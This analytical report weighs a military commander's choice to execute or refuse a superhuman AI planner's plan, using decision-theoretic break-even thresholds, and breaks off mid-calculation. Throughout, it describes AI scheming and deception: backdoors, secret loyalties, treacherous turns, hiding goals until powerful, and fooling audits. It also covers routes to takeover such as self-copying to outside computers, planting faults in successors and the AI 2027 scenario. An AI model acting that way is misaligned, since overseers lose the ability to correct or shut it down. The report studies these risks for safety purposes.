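# Limited Military Gains and Unlimited Losses in Trusting a Superhuman AI Planner

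## What choice does the commander face?

A military plan sets out how a commander will use forces, supplies and time to reach an objective. Staff officers write most plans today, and a commander who doubts one can question the people who wrote it, compare it with doctrine and ask for another. This report uses *planner* to mean an AI system that produces military plans better than human staffs can produce or audit. A commander who used a planner would lose much of the ability to check plans. Some of the planner's best plans would look like blunders to experienced officers, and others would rest on so many interacting calculations that nobody could follow them before the time to act had passed.

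Suppose an AI planner offers a commander a plan for a campaign. The planner has a better record than the staff, in wargames and in earlier operations, but the staff can find no reason for the plan's oddest steps. The commander can execute the plan, or refuse it and use the best plan the staff can write. One argument for refusing is that the plan can win, at most, this campaign, but if the planner secretly works towards some other end, executing the plan could help an AI system gain decisive power, after which humans could no longer correct or remove it. On this view, a commander who assigns even a modest probability to that outcome should refuse the plan.

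### "Alien Oracles"

Half of this problem, the plan that nobody can understand, is familiar at the US Army War College. *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, a Breaking Defense dispatch from the college, described a choice between following a computer the way a traveller follows GPS and throwing away a strategy that might be superhuman. Hill and Blair (2025) examined the dilemma at more length in *Alien Oracles*. Andrew Hill holds a chair of management at the college, and Dustin Blair is an Army officer who was chief of fires at US Army Cyber Command when the article appeared.

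Hill and Blair open with the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union advance on the city had stalled. Major General Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, march his army between two enemy forces and attack Vicksburg from the rear, with no protected line of retreat across the Mississippi. The doctrine of the time called for secure supplies, a safe base and concentrated force. Major General William Tecumseh Sherman, an able commander, predicted defeat. He followed orders anyway, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect future commanders to be in Sherman's position, with an AI system in Grant's.

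The argument starts with what AI systems can do. They can find patterns in millions of wargames and sensor records that no person would notice, and they can learn by playing against themselves instead of from human examples, so they aren't limited to human habits. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned this way and reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within hours.

Hill and Blair base the dilemma on the claim that the more original a plan is, the less its readers will understand it at first. Their main evidence is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go masters took the move for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair also cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that mastered the video game StarCraft II with strategies that top players found bizarre. A few cases from games are weak support for a general law. Strong programs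 also play many moves that any master would choose, and most moves that look like mistakes are mistakes. But the cases do support the narrower claim that once a player is far stronger than the experts, their disapproval is weak evidence against its moves, and this claim is enough for the dilemma.

Hill and Blair think that asking the planner to explain itself would not help much, because a system can produce a plausible account after the fact that has little to do with the computation behind the plan. They compare it to a parent's story about Santa Claus, which satisfies the child but is wrong about where the presents came from. Officers in wartime do not have time to tell a faithful explanation from a comforting one. Training them to be more sceptical slows decisions. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders delayed decisions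 while they questioned the system's logic. A commander who rejects every plan that he or she cannot understand may also lose to an enemy who accepts such plans.

Hill and Blair give up on explanation and propose two checks, borrowed from artillery, that don't require anyone to understand the plan. A battery fires only when independently calculated firing solutions match within a tolerance. Similarly, different teams would build several AI systems using different algorithms or training data. The systems would work on the same problem, and a plan would gain trust when their outputs converge. Hill and Blair call this calibration by consensus. In calibration by disagreement, humans step in when the systems diverge and look for bias, bad data or erratic behaviour, much as gunners watch where a first round lands and correct their aim.

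This check would probably catch many ordinary errors, though the artillery analogy is weaker than it looks. Physics gives a firing problem one right answer, but a campaign can have many good plans, so two sound planners may well disagree. A check that rewards agreement will therefore tend to pass the conventional plan and hold back a good but unconventional one like Move 37. Gunners also see where the shell lands before they correct their aim, while a commander who compares models learns only how far they differ from one another, not how far they all are from the truth.

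A larger gap concerns loyalty. Sherman doubted Grant's judgement but had no reason to doubt his loyalty, and Hill and Blair note that Sherman knew and trusted him. The question does not arise for AlphaGo, because the rules of Go fixed what counted as winning and nothing beyond the board was at stake. A planner in a war directs real forces if the commander follows it, so the commander has to ask what the plan is for as well as whether it will work.

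### Credence, expected value and hidden objectives

In decision theory, a *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim in light of the evidence. The *expected value* of a choice is found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

If victory in a campaign is worth 10 units and defeat is worth −5, a staff plan with an even chance of success has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Based on the planner's record, the commander is 80% confident that its plan will succeed, which gives that plan an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. On these figures, the commander should execute the planner's plan even without understanding any of it. Patients reason similarly when they take a drug whose chemistry they can't explain, and Hill and Blair similarly want trust to rest on results.

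That calculation allows for only two outcomes, victory and defeat. It leaves out the possibility that the planner has a *hidden objective*, a goal that shapes its output but that it does not reveal. A *subverted planner* serves objectives other than its commander's, whether training produced them or a person or state planted them. Such a planner might offer a plan that wins the campaign and also serves its other objective, and that plan would count as a success in the calculation.

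A long run of victories is good evidence of the planner's skill but little evidence of its loyalty, because a subverted planner that needed its commander's trust would win just as often. Suppose the commander initially sees a 2% chance that the planner is subverted, and that a loyal planner and a subverted one would each win nine wargames in ten. After a hundred wargames, the chance is still 2%, because under Bayes' rule, results that are equally likely from either kind of planner don't change the odds. The record would help only if subverted planners sometimes made mistakes that loyal ones do not.

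### How a planner could become subverted

Subversion could come from training, from an adversary's tampering, or from a secret loyalty to some person.

Developers train present AI systems by rewarding outputs rather than by writing in goals line by line, and training strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded outputs. A planner rewarded for winning simulated wars might come to pursue its commander's victory, or it might acquire another goal that coincided with victory in the simulator, such as controlling as many resources as possible. Both goals would produce similar plans during training, but the plans could differ later, when the planner had opportunities that the simulator never offered. Nobody would have intended the second goal, and the developer might know no more about it than the commander does.

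A hostile state could tamper with the planner by corrupting its training data or altering the finished model, so that it behaves normally until some trigger appears, perhaps the name of a particular theatre of war. Engineers call such a hidden response a backdoor. The planner's hidden objective would then come from a human enemy, who would want its plans to lose battles or expose positions.

A secret loyalty would come from an insider, who could be an executive or engineer at the developer or an official with access to the model. The insider would train the planner to advance the insider's interests while appearing to serve the chain of command. The planner could still win the campaign while bringing troops or command networks under the insider's influence. The insider may also take part in the audits meant to detect the loyalty.

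These origins matter to the argument because they can lead to different losses. A planner that pursues a goal of its own could become impossible for anyone to correct. A planner with a backdoor or a secret loyalty still serves someone, whom other people can in principle fight, bargain with or outlive. If one person seized power with a superhuman planner, the result might be about as bad and last as long, but that claim needs a separate argument.

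Hill and Blair's consensus check would also work differently against each threat. If an enemy had tampered with one planner out of five, the other four would probably disagree with it. Goals that arise in training are harder to expose, because companies that work separately still use similar methods and overlapping data, so their systems could share a fault. A secret loyalty would stand out if it were in only one company's model, but if the insider could reach every model the military buys, the commander would have no good reason to be reassured by their agreement.

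### Plain error

An AI system can also make mistakes that don't serve any objective. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes a case from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. A report circulated in the US military that placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the military planned to intercept the ship.

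The claim came from a chatbot that an analyst at a special operations command had used to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which its recipients treated like any other. According to *US military AI blunder*, Hindustan Times' summary of CNN's findings, four sources described the move towards an interception, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board while aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report, discovered AI's role in it and stopped the operation.

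All the sources are anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a defence official who declined to discuss specific intelligence reports and affirmed the department's commitment to "rigorous verification". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that one of CNN's sources said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community.

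A boarding could have set off a clash between two nuclear powers, so an error is not necessarily less dangerous than subversion just because nobody intended it. Unlike an error, though, subversion is directed toward a goal. A chatbot's mistakes are no more likely to occur where the checks are weakest, and a second look has a fair chance of finding them, as it did here. A subverted planner that could predict the second look would choose a plan that survives it. Its hidden objective would also push many decisions in the same direction, whereas mistakes vary and partly cancel out.

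The episode is less reassuring about checking. People can find out what a ship is carrying without AI, yet the operation was already under way before anyone questioned the report. A staff that doubted an AI planner's campaign plan would have no document like a ship's manifest to check it against.

### Military planning with AI by late 2026

Armed forces already use AI in much of the work around planning. The United States used it more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Models such as Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence data to flag possible targets for commanders. Claude worked inside Maven, a military system that merges satellite images, drone feeds, radar data and signals intelligence. According to the Air Force Times, Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike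 packages, while Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The paper cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. Of these uses, simulation is the closest to planning. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that the model was used in the attack on Iran (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*), but the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it used the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weight any commander gave to a simulation.

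The same strikes showed how hard it can be to stop using such a tool, since President Trump had ordered federal agencies to drop Claude only hours before. The order followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *AI on the battlefield*). Olson judged that the Pentagon would need months to untangle Claude from its systems, and the Pentagon's deadline for removing it was six months, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists further arrangements with SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. To be free to refuse an AI system's advice, a commander needs a staff that can work without it.

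Other programmes have more modest purposes. GenAI.mil, a platform that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced for military personnel, helps them research questions, format documents and analyse video, according to the official description quoted in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Next Generation Command and Control links previously separate systems and analyses their data to give staffs a continuous picture of the battlefield. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College paper, treats it as an example of AI in the planning process.

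No public report describes a superhuman AI planner in military use. The systems in use sort, rank, draft and simulate faster than people can. An officer could still check most of their output one item at a time, for instance by asking whether a building on the target list is really a depot, although at 1,000 targets a day few items can get much attention. A superhuman planner would design the whole campaign, and do it better than the officers who had to judge its plan. Governments keep their most capable military systems secret, so the lack of a public report is only moderate evidence that no superhuman planner exists.

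## How does the argument for refusing work, in numbers?

The argument for refusing the plan has four premises:

1. The gain is limited. Executing the plan can win this campaign, at most.
2. The loss is lasting and vastly larger than the gain.
3. The planner may be subverted.
4. Nobody can check the plan well enough, in the time available, to tell whether it serves a hidden objective.

If all four premises are true, a commander who thinks there is even a small chance that the planner is subverted may have enough reason to refuse. The list is a reconstruction, because no single source makes this whole argument about a war plan. The first premise comes from how the commander's choice is set up, and the other three have published support.

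### Support for the premises

Hill and Blair defend the fourth premise, though they worry about a planner's judgement rather than its loyalty. *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect catastrophe from AI that outthinks people, goes further and claims that humans can't foresee all the options a smarter system considers. It adds that the system's outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so reading them can't settle whether the consequences will be good. On this view, if humans can follow every effect of an AI's plan in advance, the AI is worse at planning than they are. That is too strong as a general rule, because checking is often easier than inventing, and many people can verify a proof they could never have found. But a campaign plan, unlike a proof, has no fixed rules of inference that a reader could apply line by line.

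Checking a plan against known facts offers limited protection. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a medical example. A decision maker knows that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Some attribute splits the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, and an AI reports how the attribute relates to the need for treatment. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An honest AI reports this, and the right patients get treated. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report agrees with everything the decision maker knows. The decision maker then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it.

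For the third premise, *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, also names tampering and training as sources of subversion. To show how training can instil the wrong goal, it describes an agent that learned to navigate obstacle courses with a coin at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going right.

That agent wasn't hiding anything. A more worrying case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system conceals its bad behaviour until humans can no longer prevent it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes how the evaluation team tried to produce one by training agents in simple simulated environments where the rewards favoured it. None arose from the training,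 but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the data or by having agents imitate examples. The result suggests that tampering is the easier way to subvert an AI system, though small agents in toy environments are weak evidence about a superhuman planner.

The second premise has the least support when applied to war plans. CNAS names two areas where misalignment may be difficult or impossible to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, and a model that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to them. Neither activity is campaign planning, so anyone making the argument still has to explain how a campaign plan could lead to either.

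### The break-even rule

Let G be the expected value of the planner's plan minus that of the best plan the staff can write. In the earlier example, these values were 7 and 2.5, so G was 4.5. Let L be the size of the loss if humans permanently lose control.

Refusing has a value of 0 because G and L are both measured from what the commander would have without the planner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a similar reference point, the baseline value, which is the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI. The paper describes catastrophe as the AI undoing benefits that past human activity has built up, which helps explain why L could be so much larger than G. The zero leaves out the dangers of refusing, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which CNAS quotes, ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect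 alignment.

The commander assigns probability p to the planner being subverted. If it is subverted, executing this plan has probability q of causing the lasting loss. The overall probability that executing the plan causes the lasting loss, r, is p times q. If p is 2% and q is 5%, r is 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

A subverted planner may still deliver victory, as in the earlier wargame example. *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains that humans who detect that an AI system is misaligned will usually shut it down or modify it, so a system trying to avoid this has an incentive to behave well until it has enough power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with King Lear, whose elder daughters flatter him until they have his power and then turn him out into a storm. If subverted planners win in the meantime, the commander receives G in every case that does not end in the lasting loss, and these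 include most of the cases in which the planner is subverted.

The expected value of executing the plan is therefore

(1 − r)G − rL.

Executing and refusing are equally good when this equals 0. Rearranging gives G = r(G + L), so the break-even value of r is

r = G / (G + L).

Since r is p times q, dividing by q gives the break-even credence:

p = G / (q(G + L)).

A commander should refuse if their credence is above this threshold and execute if it is below. Doctors use the same kind of rule to decide how probable a disease must be before they treat it without a certain diagnosis.

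In the table, G is 1, so L is the number of gains of this size that the loss would cancel. The 5% value for q is only illustrative.

| L, when G = 1 | Break-even r | Break-even credence, when q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | None: no credence justifies refusal |
| 100 | 1.0% | About 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 0.002% |

In the first row, dividing 9.1% by 5% gives 182%. No credence can exceed 100%, so even a commander who was certain that the planner was subverted should execute the plan. The commander would still win the campaign without lasting harm 19 times in 20, and the expected value of executing the plan would be 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. When q is 5%, refusal can be right only if L is more than 19 times G.

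This row depends heavily on the assumption that subverted planners deliver victory. An enemy who had planted a backdoor would probably want the plan to fail. If a subverted planner never delivered the gain, the break-even credence would be G / (G + qL), which is about 67% for L = 10 but still about 2% for L = 1,000, because the missing victories are small compared with a loss that large.

At L = 1,000, executing almost breaks even for a commander with a credence of 2%, with an expected value of 0.999 − 1, or −0.001. At L = 1,000,000, a credence of one in 50,000 is enough to make the expected value negative.

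### What the verdict depends on

Two officers who agree on p and q can still disagree about whether to execute a plan. Suppose both put p at 2% and q at 5%, but one thinks the loss would be 100 times the gain and the other thinks it would be 10,000 times. The first officer's break-even credence is about 20%, so he executes. The second officer's is 0.2%, so she refuses. More evidence about the planner's loyalty would settle their disagreement only if it moved p below 0.2% or above 20%.

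Estimates of L/G can easily differ this much. If the plan would save 8,000 lives, and a lasting loss of control would be as bad as the deaths of all eight billion people now alive, L is a million times G. If the plan would instead end a war before it killed eight million people, L is a thousand times G. Counting future generations would raise the ratio, perhaps enormously. The ratio would be lower if people lost control but still lived in comfort.

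Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates a similar threshold for humanity as a whole, the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. If U₀ is the welfare of a world without the AI, U₁ is the welfare of a world where the AI works well, and extinction counts as 0, society should use the AI when the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁. This is the same as the commander's threshold, because the gain G is U₁ − U₀ and the loss L is U₀, so G / (G + L) = (U₁ − U₀)/U₁ = 1 − U₀/U₁.

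Jones finds that the acceptable risk of extinction depends mostly on *risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Society should accept a risk of up to 35% if risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% if it is 2, and 1.9% if it is 3. The last two limits imply that the loss from extinction is about 19 and 52 times the gain, respectively. These ratios (L/G) are low because Jones's gain is rapid, permanent growth for everyone. One campaign is worth far less, so the commander's L/G should be much higher and the acceptable risk much lower.

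Another of Jones's results shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. If the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In a version where society discounts the future very little and the AI brings unlimited consumption as well as longer lives, the acceptable risk is above 90%. Because a lasting gain can outweigh a large chance of a lasting loss, the argument works only if the commander's gain is small and temporary.

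Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar comparison in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but in their model misaligned AI kills everyone at once. With AI-driven growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of misalignment. (Their text gives 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since their table gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) With a risk aversion of 1 the limit is 45%, and with 2 it is about 0.001%. Jones's limit of 4.9% also assumes a risk aversion of 2. His growth rate is lower, but the gap arises mainly because Growiec and Prettner's model puts the value of present living standards much closer to the maximum that any amount of consumption could provide. Neither paper shows what limit a commander should use, but together they show that careful people who agree about AI can apply the same rule and reach limits that differ by a factor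 of thousands.

Growiec and Prettner also point out that a few political leaders or company heads will probably make such decisions for everyone, and that these people may have an unusually high tolerance for risk. A commander who counts only his or her own country's interests will use too small a value for L, because only one side gains from winning, while the loss of control would harm everybody, including neutral countries and the enemy's civilians.

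The chance q affects the result as strongly as L/G does. With L at 1,000, lowering q from 5% to 0.5% raises the break-even credence from 2% to 20%, and raising q to 50% lowers it to 0.2%. Unlike p, q depends on the plan. It is much higher for a plan to connect every command network to the planner's own software than for a supply convoy's route, which gives a subverted planner few ways to gain lasting power.

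Published estimates of catastrophe can't simply replace r. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, multiplies the probabilities of three premises to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. That figure covers all the power-seeking AI systems that people might deploy, so the chance that one plan for one campaign causes the catastrophe should be much smaller.

It would also be a mistake to raise G without raising q. Jones notes that the AI most able to raise living standards is also the AI most likely to threaten human existence. The same probably holds for planners, since one that can find a brilliant way to win can also find a way to gain power, and its best plans may need wider access to forces and networks. When L is much larger than G, the break-even credence is roughly G/(qL), so it hardly changes if a better planner doubles both G and q. A commander therefore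 can't assume that a more impressive plan justifies more risk.

Partial trust may be an alternative to refusal. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the decision maker can let the AI influence decisions about only 1% of patients, so the AI can cause at most 1% of all patients to get the wrong treatment. The possible gain shrinks as well. A commander could similarly execute only the parts of a plan that give the planner no new access, which would lower q. This works less well in war, because a subverted planner might need only one well-chosen step, whereas harm to patients adds up one patient at a time.

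### The modest and absolute versions

The argument has a modest version, in which L is finite but very large, and an absolute version, in which L is infinite. In the modest version, the break-even credence approaches zero as L grows but never reaches it, so a commander with good enough evidence of the planner's loyalty can execute the plan. In the absolute version, the break-even credence is zero, so the commander must refuse the plan if the credence q is above zero, however much the plan would gain.

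Leben (2020), in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, sets out an absolute argument against creating general AI. It holds that a plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss and is plausible, so the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Leben finds each premise credible, but he concludes that the infinite losses on each side cancel out, because humanity might also die out for lack of AI.

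*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) measures harm by how long destruction lasts as well as by how much it destroys, so harm that lasts forever is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite harm, which no finite gain can balance. The modest version of the argument can become this one if the commander gives future years the same weight as present ones. In Jones's model, when AI doesn't reduce mortality, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount on future years approaches zero, even if the AI would bring unlimited consumption.

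The absolute version of the argument forbids every plan, so it gives the commander no reason to prefer the human staff's plan to the planner's. An enemy agent who had infiltrated the staff might write a plan that leads, through some unlikely chain of events, to a lasting loss of the same kind, for instance by handing an AI system to people who can't control it. The chance is tiny, but an infinite L makes any chance above zero decisive. The commander would therefore have to refuse the staff's plan as well, and even a plan that he or she wrote alone, since enemies can deceive commanders too. Checking the staff's plan wouldn't reduce the chance to zero, because MIRI grants that nobody could guarantee the safety of a plan from an unaligned human who was as clever as the checker and was trying to fool them.

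Leben limits his argument in a way that might answer this objection, as do Taleb and colleagues. Leben counts only risks that pass a threshold of plausibility, and he suggests that the risk of the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole and destroying the Earth may not pass it. The risk of an infiltrated staff causing a permanent loss of human control might not pass either. But then a slight difference in plausibility can decide whether a risk forbids everything or counts for nothing, so a commander would need a very good reason to set the threshold at one point and not another.

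Taleb and colleagues apply their principle only to irreversible ruin that could spread through a whole system, in order to avoid "paranoia and paralysis". They also treat some risks as practically zero, such as natural variation, which the Earth has survived trillions of times. A defender of the absolute version could argue that the risk from human staffs is also practically zero, since spies have infiltrated them for centuries without ending human control of the world. But that record is far shorter, and almost all of it comes from a time when no staff could have caused such a loss. Taleb and colleagues also reject the argument that ruin is unlikely because it hasn't happened yet.

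The modest version deals with the human staff more easily. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 1% chance that an infiltrator is writing the staff's plans, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a plan would lead to a lasting loss of control, since colleagues can catch a human infiltrator or undo what he did. The overall risk is then one in 100 million. If L is a million times G, the break-even risk is about one in a million, so the staff's plan passes easily. The planner's plan, with p at 2% and q at 5%, carries a risk of one in a thousand and fails by a wide margin. This difference in risk gives the commander a reason to treat the two plans differently.

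These figures are invented, and some changes to them would alter the result. If L is a billion times G, the break-even risk is about one in a billion, and the human staff fails the test too. So even with a finite loss, the argument can prove too much if the loss is large enough. Anyone who relies on the modest version has to defend both an upper and a lower limit on L.

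## How could a plan for one campaign cost humans lasting control?

The argument for refusing works only if L is large and q, the chance that executing a subverted planner's plan causes a lasting loss of control, isn't negligible. The earlier calculations mostly used 5% for q without justifying that figure. A campaign plan covers the movement of brigades and fuel for a few months, so it isn't obvious how carrying one out could leave an AI system with power that nobody can take back.

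The plan could give the planner power directly, if carrying it out means connecting the planner to forces or networks. Or the plan could succeed, and people could then choose to give the planner power. Published work describes parts of both processes, though mostly for AI systems in general.

### Routes from a plan to lasting control

Humans could lose control most directly through a plan that works only if AI systems direct part of the war effort. It might need thousands of drones to change targets faster than officers can approve, or one system to schedule every factory, port and railway that supplies the front. A commander could find either requirement reasonable. CNAS notes that planning systems generally lack the authority to execute decisions, but that one that could speed up operational planning would reach its full potential only if the military integrated it with command systems.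 A loyal planner's plan might therefore require the same access as a subverted planner's, and the commander couldn't tell from that requirement alone whether the planner was loyal.

Wider access could also make it easier for a planner to copy itself to outside computers, as CNAS fears. Its operators would then lose most of their usual means of changing it or shutting it down. Whether a model can copy itself out depends on its hacking skill, its connections and the defences around it. CNAS expects that national security agencies may face the problem first, because they are the most likely to use models with the strongest offensive hacking skills. A plan that linked the planner's isolated network to others could give it the connection it needed to escape, and the staff might see only a faster way to pass orders to allies.

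The planner wouldn't need to direct a whole army to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Holding a capital for a week is much easier than holding power for good, so past coups are better evidence that a planner could seize power than that it could keep it.

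A plan could also contain nothing harmful and still help a subverted planner. If the plan succeeds, the commander's superiors could be impressed enough to give the next one more forces and less review. Hill and Blair's proposal to base trust on results would encourage this. The risk is hard to assign to any one campaign. If ten victories in a row raised the chance of a lasting loss from zero to 20%, the average campaign would contribute only two percentage points, and each commander could think their own decision hardly mattered.

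Officers who no longer write plans will probably get worse at writing them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe how long-term users of AI tools can come to defer to them too much. They consider this a particular problem for high-level strategic goals, which can take a long time to prove wrong. They also note that an institution may keep its old goals because replacing the AI system that pursues them would cost too much. They don't measure the skills of military staffs, so the speed of the decline is a guess. No public account describes Claude planning whole campaigns, yet the Pentagon allowed six months for removing it, which suggests that dependence can develop early.

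The people who might object could lose their influence too. According to Forethought, human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. A government that replaces soldiers with machines removes that check. Officials also lose the leverage they had from being able to resign in protest when AI does their work. Forethought adds that a military may see poorly vetted AI as the lesser evil if it believes its country's existence is at stake.

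In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang examine the effects of civil wars, proxy wars and every other kind of conflict except war between great powers. They suggest that time pressure and scarce resources could lead governments to deploy AI systems before making them safe. In a long war, a state with a failing administration could also let AI take over intelligence, coordination and decisions, which would give a misaligned system more information and more freedom to act. Fighting could then make it harder to notice that a system had gone wrong, to prove that it was responsible, and to reach the machines and shut them down.

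Kempkey and her co-authors also give reasons for doubt. They note that leaders at war may prefer reliable systems because a failure could be disastrous, that AI may help officials instead of replacing them, and that satellite images may make war zones easier to monitor. They call loss of control the "most speculative" of the three dangers they study and decline to quantify it. They are also unsure whether these wars add more pressure than ordinary competition over AI would. Hasty deployment mainly raises p, because more faulty planners enter service, while wider powers and weaker detection raise q. The paper therefore gives some reason to think q is higher in war than in peace, but no reason to estimate it at 5% rather than 0.5%.

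Finally, a planner could influence the systems that replace it. Developers would probably want to train the next planner on the records of successful campaigns, and a subverted planner would have written many of those records. CNAS compares a model that helps build its successors to a trusted insider. Such a model could produce training data that reinforces its own tendencies, plant backdoors, or overlook faults when it evaluates a successor. One failure could spread indefinitely, including to more capable systems, where it would do more damage. Forethought describes a similar process for secret loyalties, in which each generation of AI makes the next one loyal to the same person. A military that audits the model it buys may therefore be too late to stop an earlier model from subverting it.

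This route best explains how one campaign could have permanent effects, because the planner's influence could continue after the military retired it. But a planner that only supplies examples has much less influence than a model that writes the training code, and a developer would mix the planner's examples with data from many other sources.

### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these routes in one imagined history. A leading American company builds an AI system called Agent-4, whose goals differ from the company's. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and military leaders. It might already be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still unplug it, so it builds influence by giving excellent advice.

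In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and a Chinese AI system makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries give AI a larger part in their armed forces and set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. A year later they agree to stop the arms build-up and replace both systems with a jointly designed one. The two misaligned systems have secretly arranged this deal to serve their own goals. Their successor waits until its robots have made humans unnecessary, then kills the humans in 2030.

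The officials in this story hand over power for ordinary reasons, such as good advice and fear of a rival, which makes it more believable than a sudden robot revolt. It is still a scenario, not evidence. Its writers say their account of superhuman strategy is guesswork, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They say they aren't particularly attached to this version, and they also wrote an ending in which humans stay in control. Detail can make a story feel more convincing, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

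The scenario is also of little use for estimating q for one plan. Agent-4 already had significant control over its developer's daily work before its successor advised any general, and the takeover required decisions by many people over more than two further years. So a commander who refused one campaign plan in 2028 would probably not have changed the outcome.

### Why q might be small

A campaign plan gives an AI planner few ways to gain power. If the planner has no direct access to forces or networks, it can affect the world only through the orders that people choose to give. Each order must help to win the campaign, or at least seem to. For the planner to gain lasting control, some of these orders must also bring it closer to that control, and few orders are likely to do both.

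Thousands of people carry out a campaign, and any of them might object. An engineer could refuse to join two networks, or a lawyer could block a transfer of authority, without understanding the rest of the plan. But each of them sees only a small part of it, and a harmful pattern might be visible only in the whole. Soldiers also follow orders they think are mistaken, as Sherman did at Vicksburg.

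Other powerful actors would resist as well. Forethought argues that if everyone had access to equally capable AI, groups could keep each other in check, and it recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several providers. CNAS suggests using at least two independent developers so that an agency can use one model to check another. The enemy in the campaign would also have good reason to attack any network that made the planner stronger. These protections would be weaker if one developer were far ahead, and they could fail if rival AI systems cooperated, as they do in *AI 2027*.

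A subverted planner might not try to gain control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that, although disempowering humanity would help an AI system achieve most goals, there is no reason to expect an attempt if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The paper still concludes that people should take the risk of a takeover seriously. For a planner, the main drawback would be discovery, so a planner that expected to plan many more campaigns could do better by waiting. That lowers the direct risk from today's plan, but victory would still lead people to trust the planner more, and it could use that trust later.

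The value of q also depends on how the planner became subverted. Suppose the commander thinks a subverted planner is equally likely to have an enemy's backdoor, meant only to lose the campaign, or goals it acquired in training. If the backdoor has no chance of causing a lasting loss and the goals have a 10% chance, then q is 5%, the average of the two.

### Multiplying the steps

Each further step that a takeover requires lowers q. Suppose that a subverted planner's plan causes a lasting loss only if four things go wrong:

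1. Reviewers approve the access that the plan calls for.
2. The military leaves that access in place after the campaign.
3. Auditors miss what the planner does with it.
4. Nobody manages to remove the planner once its aims become clear.

If each failure has a 50% chance and the four are independent, then

q = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6%.

The four failures probably aren't independent. A government that approves risky access without much thought is also likely to leave it in place and to audit it badly. Suppose there is an even chance that the government is careless or careful. Under a careless government, each failure has an 80% chance, and under a careful one it has a 20% chance. The overall chance of each failure is still 50%, but the chance of all four is now

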